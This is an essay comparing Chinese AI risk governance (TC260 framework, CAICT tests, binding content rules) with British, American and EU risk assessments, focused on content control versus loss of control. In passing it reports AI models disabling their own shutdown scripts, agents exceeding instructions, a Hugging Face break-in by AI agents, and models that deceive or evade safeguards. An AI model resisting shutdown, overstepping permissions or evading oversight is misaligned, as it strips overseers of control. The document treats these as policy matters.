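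A better excuse is that in 2024 there was no accepted way to test whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas a company can check for forbidden phrases with a keyword library. This excuse is getting weaker, because CAICT has since added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. Habit may matter too. Companies will naturally build the tests they need for filing, and CAICT observed in November 2025 that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

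Another possibility is that existing law already covers the worst misuse. Making a chemical weapon is a crime whether or not someone uses a chatbot to do it, so regulators may have felt no need to repeat the point in AI rules. This explanation fits weapons and hacking but not loss of control, where there may be no criminal to charge.

### Whether guidance will become law

Another objection is that guidance may soon become binding, so a count of current obligations is already out of date. Sheehan and Singer note that some of the labelling standards in TC260's January 2025 plan were in force within nine months. Version 2.0 of the framework also contains measures on loss of control that could be turned into standards fairly easily. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", which engineers can build and inspectors can test. It also calls for people to keep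 the final decision at critical stages.

Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that users and security firms could draft group standards together, and that some of these might become industry or national standards.

But the example of fast action concerned content. Regulators had been working on labels since 2023 and could already order platforms to apply them. No measure on loss of control has yet gone through the same process. Sheehan and Singer, who take the new attention to large-scale risks seriously, still think content controls are unlikely to lose their leading place.

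A national AI law would be the most obvious place for a binding duty on dangerous models. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded in late 2025 that the law was not an urgent priority. Officials have since said that research on a law is speeding up. If a law passes without addressing loss of control, the argument from binding rules will be much stronger.

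### More space for agents, and innovation first

Version 3.0 gives far more space than version 1.0 to agents and to AI that departs from its instructions. This does not necessarily mean that priorities have changed, because the framework is voluntary and can be expanded without delaying any company.

TC260 also still calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the opening paragraph of the framework's principles. The same sentence makes preventing and defusing AI risks the "starting point and end goal" of governance, which can fairly be cited as evidence against ranking innovation above safety. Even if the framework does prefer innovation to safety, that doesn't establish which safety risk comes first.

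The state requires filing, keyword libraries and test banks to control content, even though they slow companies down. It has not accepted a comparable slowdown to prevent loss of control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China was taking part in international discussions of frontier risks without imposing binding safety requirements that might make its developers less competitive. A few months later, Sheehan and Singer similarly wrote that China weighs the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks "in both rhetoric and practice".

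On balance, the argument's conclusion holds, but for a broader reason than its premises give. Political security ranks high on all three measures of priority: it stands first in the Party's security doctrine, threats to ideology appear in TC260's guidance, and subversion opens the list of tested risks. Loss of control now appears in speeches and guidance, but almost nowhere in binding rules. So far, Chinese leaders have been willing to sacrifice more to prevent forbidden speech than to prevent loss of control, though they may privately consider a rogue AI important.

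Social risks matter as much to the conclusion as political ones. Most of the tested risks, and all of the CAC's published cases, involve fraud, bigotry, the unauthorized use of people's faces or harm to children, which many governments also oppose. Censorship is therefore the smaller part of Chinese AI regulation.

### Whom the framework addresses

TC260's passages on catastrophe may be diplomacy if it writes mainly for foreigners, but they are more likely to reflect real concern and lead to rules if it writes for Chinese officials and companies. Sheehan and Singer give evidence for both readings of version 2.0.

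Some analysts think the framework is mostly for domestic use, because Chinese standards followed version 1.0 and the launch took place at a domestic event. As evidence of an international purpose, they cite the official English text, the link to Chinese diplomacy, and calls for countries to share information on new AI threats. They think the framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

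Version 3.0 and its publicity strengthen the domestic reading in some ways. The document has nine pages of guidelines in Chinese for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, which are unlikely to have been written for diplomats. Wen Yuheng told CCTV News viewers that companies that followed the framework voluntarily would earn more trust from consumers, an argument aimed at Chinese managers. Xinhua's notice of the release attributes the new version to new trends in AI, not to diplomacy.

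China still addresses a foreign audience. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped with the drafting, told CCTV News that China's approach offers a practical reference for AI governance worldwide, and stressed help for countries in the global South.

Different passages seem to be written for different readers. The guidelines and the appendix on agents are for people who build and run AI systems in China. The passages on the most alarming risks often include calls for international agreement. TC260 wants commonly agreed rules for catastrophic risks, and it calls for international consensus in the same principle that covers loss of control. So Sheehan and Singer's conclusion is convincing for the document as a whole, but it gives less support to the sincerity of the passages that most interest foreign safety researchers. The box on models that disabled their own shutdown scripts is an exception,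 because it describes a practical problem and contains no request to other countries.

### Hopeful readings of Chinese statements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that warns of extinction from superhuman AI. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and experts as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. The memo includes Xi's July speech and his agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

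Seven of the memo's twelve entries are government statements, and five come from experts or their organisations. The experts are more outspoken. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

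All seven government entries come from international settings: the United Nations, Davos, the British summit at Bletchley Park, a meeting with an American president, a diplomatic initiative and two conferences in Shanghai with foreign guests. None is a rule for Chinese companies. The entries are decent evidence for the memo's main claim, that China is willing to talk, but much weaker evidence that China ranks loss of control high at home.

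Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backs the network mainly because it wants a role in global discussions. CnAISDA's activities support this view. It launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it showed few signs of testing models itself. Some of its members do test models, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

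Their paper came out before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, so it may understate how far the experts' ideas have now spread. They suggested then that the network might be influencing the leadership's thinking. Ideas that a government first adopts for diplomatic reasons can also outlast those reasons, once officials have to write them into documents and answer questions about them.

### The DigiChina forum of July 2026

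In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, contributors disagreed about more than how hopeful to be. Lu, one of the more hopeful, writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Xi gave AI's "inherent and secondary" risks a prominent place, and he had already spoken about safety at a science conference a few days earlier. She calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She also sees self-interest in it, because a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with concerns that others share. She leaves open whether actions will follow.

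Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects that they will. She thinks the speech showed that regulation and ethics had become a much higher priority within the government, and that the most likely early results are more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. Those changes would bring binding rules much closer to covering the dangers that the 31 tested risks leave out. But she also thinks China will keep pursuing open-source AI, partly because it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

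Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, is more cautious about what Xi meant. She knows of no earlier time when he mentioned loss of control specifically for AI, which she finds significant. But she notes that "controllable" is a flexible term in Chinese policy, and she doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. An essay in a leading Party journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose that kind of control even if its AI systems always obeyed, by letting them make too many decisions.

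Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, argues that Xi and the agencies that published plans alongside his speech were addressing developing countries that fear being left out of the AI economy, so Washington's reaction hardly matters to them. She thinks the offer is attractive to most of the world, which has no frontier AI companies. But she doubts that anyone will believe China would put its promises of diversity and equality before its political preferences. For instance, Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

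These readings can be reconciled. Xi can want influence in developing countries and also fear an AI that nobody can stop, and his speech could reflect both. Arcesati proposes watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research would suggest that leaders are worried about how models behave. Tighter regulation could suggest the same if it meant the capability tests that Schaefer predicts, but a longer list of forbidden topics would suggest the older concern with content.

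## How the Chinese list compares with Western assessments

China's binding AI rules deal mainly with content. It is hard to test whether Western governments instead put catastrophes first, because governments write about AI risk in such different kinds of documents. British officials score events like floods and cyberattacks, American intelligence agencies describe adversaries, the European Union (EU) asks AI companies to manage particular dangers, and TC260 writes guidance for later standards. TC260's framework has more about biased algorithms and the American assessment has more about drug cartels, but comparing them would show very little about how either government sees AI.

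### Which documents to compare

The closest American counterpart to TC260's framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Sheehan and Singer also compare the two. But NIST's framework is mainly a procedure for organisations to manage the risks of their own systems, so it is a poor guide to what the American government fears.

Britain has a closer match to the Chinese list in scope. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the science department has an AI risk register covering national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say how officials rank the risks.

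The September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is best compared with the Annual Threat Assessment that American intelligence agencies prepare for Congress. Both come from intelligence services, so one would expect them to focus heavily on foreign enemies.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is comparable to China's rules on generative AI and the national standard with its 31 tested risks, because all of them specify what companies should assess. Like the Chinese standard, the code is not compulsory in itself but is hard to ignore, because signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's legally binding AI Act.

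China has published no counterpart to Britain's National Risk Register. The closest document is the national emergency plan of February 2025, which names AI security as one of many dangers. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review, so it is closer to the research reports of the Chinese think tank CAICT than to anything the Chinese state has issued in its own name.

### Britain scores cyberattacks but not AI

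The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate its likelihood, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, and its impact, from minor to catastrophic. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over only two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, has a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a catastrophic impact.

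The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) does not give AI a score. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change or antimicrobial resistance, rather than an event that calls for an emergency response. Its list of the most significant risks includes pandemics, the loss of drinking water, war, terrorism, heatwaves and cyberattacks, but not AI.

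The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which gives no probabilities. It explains that such risks are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual estimates less effective. On AI, both governments have largely chosen to describe risks without estimating their likelihood, so TC260's list looks less unusual than it would beside a typical page of the British register.

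Britain does score some events that AI could make worse. When officials update the register, those responsible for each risk have to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect that risk. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make easier to carry out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new edition has scenarios for attacks on data centres, water companies and the police. Each has a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact, which can mean up to 200 deaths. The scores do not show how much AI adds to the likelihood of an attack.

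The AI chapter in the Chronic Risks Analysis largely overlaps with TC260's framework. It covers biased output, poisoned data, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, energy use and cyberattacks. Officials warn that AI could automate work in finance and insurance, and that lower employment would reduce income tax revenue. They also mention AI-designed bioweapons and the chance that open-source models will help less sophisticated attackers. TC260 gave a similar warning about open-weight models two months later.

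The chapter has no scenario in which AI escapes human control and mentions only that progress may outpace safety measures. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, Jarvis did not commit to including it, but replied that the science department's register already does. The British government therefore recognises the risk, but an emergency planner who relied on the Chronic Risks Analysis would find little sign of it.

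The rule about worst cases may partly explain this, because an official who considers the loss of control over AI highly unlikely would have to leave it out, however terrible it might be. Britain also takes the danger seriously through its AI Security Institute, which the government established "to deepen our understanding of frontier AI risks", in the words of a junior minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's tests have produced some of the best public evidence on agents that exceed their instructions, and a score in a register would add little to that.

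### American intelligence sees a race with China

In its March Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) lists its top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not on the list, so Defense One's headline, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), is too strong, although the article itself explains that the agencies treat AI as a force that shapes other threats.

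The AI section is less than two pages long, and most of it is about leadership. The agencies write that being ahead gives the United States a first-mover advantage, that the ability to make advanced chips at home is an economic and geopolitical priority, and that China is the most capable competitor and wants to overtake the United States by 2030.

The agencies address control in one general sentence, calling it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". They add that uses of AI in defence and intelligence need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard (2026), went slightly further before a Senate committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, speaking of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She did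 not describe how this might happen. TC260's box on models that disabled their own shutdown scripts is far more specific.

Chen's article is a fairer comparison, and it raises several of the same subjects as the American text from the Chinese side. Chen names American models in his section on cyberattacks, while the American agencies name China as their country's main competitor. He discusses AI that picks out targets in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and the agencies write that AI has influenced targeting in "recent conflicts". Both Chen and the agencies want their own countries to make more chips.

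In both countries, the order of risks also reflects the political leadership's priorities more than an independent judgement of which danger is greatest. Chen begins with political security, as his Party's doctrine requires. Gabbard told the committee that the assessment follows the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

Readers can easily see more rivalry in these texts than they contain. Gabbard cited an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort money from hospitals, governments and religious institutions. Defense One describes the operation as run from China, but Gabbard does not name a country in her published statement.

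The American agencies also now say less about AI-generated content. In 2024 they warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to produce fake material, watch their own populations and repress critics abroad. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes without discussing their purpose. By 2026, according to Defense One, they made no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation. Defense One connects this omission with the Trump administration's wider campaign against efforts to counter misinformation, which included shutting an office at the State Department. That explanation seems likely, since the technology for making fake videos had not become less capable.

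### The EU code and its four fixed risks

The EU comes closest to the popular picture of Western governments as worried about catastrophe. According to a comparison of company safety policies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, the safety and security chapter of the EU code requires any company that signs it to always treat four dangers as systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks through a structured process, write scenarios for each risk and run open-ended tests of its models for unexpected behaviour.

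A signatory must therefore examine loss of control even if it considers the risk remote, whereas a Chinese company filing a chatbot can choose not to, because loss of control is not among the 31 risks tested.

This chapter covers only systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, while the code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models more widely. A chapter on that subject was bound to list very large dangers, just as a Chinese standard for public chatbots was bound to list things a chatbot might say, so the contents of the two lists are weaker evidence than they seem. The EU's decision to write such a chapter is better evidence, since China has so far left the same dangers to voluntary guidance.

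California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has gone in the same direction as the EU. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, report that the state's Senate Bill 53, which is now law, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of advanced models must identify, respond to and report. A federal bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are.

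Companies also differ in whether they publish safety policies. The Future of Life Institute found published safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Chinese companies may have had internal policies, and a published policy doesn't guarantee good conduct, but outsiders need to see a company's commitments to hold it to them.

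The Western frameworks differed on which risks to include. xAI treated loss of control as one of two overarching risks. Google DeepMind covered misaligned AI only on an exploratory basis, and Meta considered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons the most urgent. Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough, although harmful manipulation is one of the EU's four risks. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. TC260 calls for rules on "catastrophic risks" without giving a threshold, and it could usefully adopt a similar definition.

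### What the International AI Safety Report adds

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support, reviews research on general-purpose AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* says the 2026 edition found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. TC260's list has entries on all three. This overlap suggests that the list reflects mainstream science, but it does not show how the Chinese government ranks these dangers, because the report assesses evidence and does not set policy.

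People who list "loss of control" as a risk may have different events in mind. Stix and colleagues compared the definition in the report's 2025 edition with the one in the EU code. In the report, the term implies that people have no clear path to regaining control, whereas the code does not require the loss to be permanent.

The difference matters for a case like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where AI agents attacked an outside platform but did not permanently escape. The break-in could count as loss of control under the European definition, but probably not under the international one. TC260 would include it, since its principle on the subject begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

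Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control to clear up the confusion. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be stopped only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. TC260 uses one Chinese word for all three. The warehouse robot that disrupts its neighbours is a deviation, whereas the warning about human survival concerns something close to strict loss of control. With separate terms, Chinese officials could ask companies to report deviations without seeming to warn of human extinction.

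### The lists side by side

The table compares what the texts cover. For Britain, it combines the Chronic Risks Analysis with the guide to the register. For the EU, it includes only the four risks that companies must always consider, though companies may identify more.

| Risk | China: framework of TC260 | Britain: AI risks listed by the UK government | United States: AI section by the U.S. Intelligence Community | EU: fixed risks, from the Future of Life Institute |
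|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Present, as a governing principle | Absent here; Jarvis places it in the science department's register | Marginal: general call for human control | Present |
| CBRN weapons | Present in versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Present: AI-designed bioweapons | Marginal: help with designing weapons in general | Present |
| Cyberattack | Present | Present | Present | Present |
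| Content and ideology | Present, including ideological security in version 1.0 | Present as disinformation | Absent, as Defense One observes | Marginal: harmful manipulation |
| Job loss | Present in version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer describe | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Supply cut-off | Present | Marginal: a separate chapter on supply chains | Marginal: priority for domestic chips | Absent |
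| Foreign rivals | Marginal: unnamed "certain countries" | Marginal: a possible AI arms race | Present: China | Absent |
| Likelihood scores | Absent | Absent for AI; present for events such as cyberattacks | Absent | Absent |

TC260 covers more of these risks than any of the others, partly because it was trying to write a comprehensive list. The American agencies were describing threats from abroad in the coming year, so the omission of jobs is not evidence that the US government is unconcerned about unemployment. Marking a risk as "present" also doesn't show how much attention a text gives it. Cyberattack is the only risk that every text clearly covers, but it gets only a clause in the American section on AI, while TC260's latest version gives it a separate heading.

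### Differences that remain

Some contrasts between the Chinese and Western texts disappear when each text is compared with a proper counterpart. These include the missing likelihoods and the stress on foreign enemies in Chen's article. Three other differences are harder to explain away.

The difference is clearest on content. British and European officials also worry about fake material, and the British register has a new entry on interference in democracy that covers foreign meddling, attacks on election systems and a worsening "online information space". But British officials are trying to protect a process that lets voters remove the government, while Chinese officials are protecting a political system that does not. A deepfake of a national leader could break the rules in either country, but an accurate, well-argued case for ending one-party rule would be a problem only in China.

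American intelligence agencies also see ideology as a security threat. In their assessment, they call the spread of Islamist ideology a fundamental threat to freedom and to the principles of Western civilisation, and describe how its promoters use technology to reach the young. They do not connect this with AI in any detail. Unlike the United States, China has made the control of ideas a condition for launching an AI product.

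China and the United States treat chip supply differently because they are in different positions. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so TC260 lists a supply cut-off as a flaw in AI systems, while American agencies discuss chips as a source of national strength. The American agencies do have some concern about supply, since they note that few regions can make the most advanced chips. If China controlled a technology that American AI companies could not replace, the entries in the two texts would probably be much more alike.

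The remaining difference is in what companies must do about the most serious risks. Unlike China's filing tests, the EU code and California's law give companies duties concerning loss of control. This is probably partly because China has been more reluctant than the EU and California to slow companies down.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, published in a Peking University journal, the Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) criticise the habit of comparing AI with nuclear technology and argue against rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear danger is concentrated, since regulators know what to look for even if they do not know who has it. With AI, they say, nobody can know beforehand what the dangers are or where they will appear, a condition they call "common ignorance". They also fear that strict, centralised control would hold back open-source development and widen the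 gap between countries with AI and those without it.

The paper is right that AI spreads much more easily than enriched uranium, and its argument also supports the British decision not to give AI a probability. But a danger can be both dispersed and catastrophic, as a new virus can be, and it does not follow that companies should be free to skip tests for known dangers. The paper is an academic view from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, not a government position, though its conclusion suits a country that relies on open models.

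### The claim that China ignores catastrophic risk

In its current framework, TC260 calls for agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks, lists human survival among the interests that need protection, and warns that self-improving AI may exceed human control. Neither the American assessment nor the British Chronic Risks Analysis is as explicit about loss of control. From these texts alone, a reader might well conclude that China was the most worried of the three governments.

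Britain has an institute that tests the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, which is also in the risk register of the government's science department. China's state-linked testers have begun similar work, but their results do not determine whether a company may launch a chatbot.

China has described catastrophic risk in detail but has not yet made companies test for it. Saying that China ignores the risk because nobody has to act on its warnings goes too far and fits the evidence much less well. TC260's guidance has turned into standards before, and its draft on risk grading already tells companies to consider how severe a failure could be.

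### The claim that Western governments put it first

Western governments give less weight to extreme AI risks than some of the researchers and companies that advise them. The 2023 statement on extinction, for instance, came from scientists and executives. The British government gives its highest impact score to a pandemic and does not score AI. The American agencies open their assessment with drugs and migration, and their discussion of AI says more about staying ahead of China than about keeping control of AI.

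Rules written specially for advanced AI come closer to putting catastrophe first. Three of the EU's four fixed risks are potentially catastrophic, and the fourth, manipulation, may be too. California's law covers loss of control, and the British institute concentrates on frontier models. But it would be odd to say that the EU as a whole puts catastrophe first, because its AI Act also regulates everyday uses such as recruitment software, where the main concern is people's rights.

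Western governments also differ too much to be treated as a single side in this comparison. On content, Britain and the EU are currently closer to each other than either is to the United States. On binding duties for AI developers, California is closer to the EU than to the federal agencies that wrote the threat assessment. How unusual China's position looks depends on which of these governments it is compared with.

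### How the lists have converged since 2024

The texts now agree most closely on cyberattacks. British officials wrote in July 2026 that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers, and TC260 wrote in September that it greatly lowers the technical threshold. Gabbard told senators in March that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. They could have reached this view independently, since all of them had seen what the new models could do.

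The resemblance is more striking on loss of control. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 uses the term for a system that breaks its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without permission, acts beyond its intended scope or undermines attempts to shut it down. A year later, TC260 described models that break rules, take permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards and refuse instructions. Its 2024 entry on the subject had been about machines that become self-aware and seek power.

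There is little sign that TC260 borrowed from such Western texts. Its first framework, which already warned of uncontrollable AI, came out before the EU had its code. Shared evidence better explains the similarity, since American legislators and Chinese standards drafters were looking at much the same experiments.

Scientists have borrowed from one another more directly. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda by an international group of experts, describes advanced systems that "come to operate outside of human control". In the Shanghai statement of the same year, Chinese and foreign scientists described systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control". Some of these experts also advise governments, so the phrase could easily reach official documents in several countries without one government copying another.

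Diplomacy explains part of the Chinese wording, especially the calls for international consensus, but it can't explain the convergence on its own. American intelligence agencies wrote their sentence on human control for Congress, in an assessment that treats China as the main competitor, so they had no reason to be polite to Beijing. However, the sentence is so general that almost any government could agree that people should control machines. A common definition of when people have lost control would be more useful.

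On content risks, by contrast, Western governments have moved apart. The United States dropped AI disinformation from its assessment in the same year that Britain added democratic interference to its register. The day before the American hearing, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, told a conference in Belgium that AI had "taken cognitive warfare to the next level", Defense One reports. TC260 had used the term "cognitive warfare" in its first framework, in 2024, but it listed the warning alongside threats to ideological security, whereas Kallas was speaking about threats to democracy.
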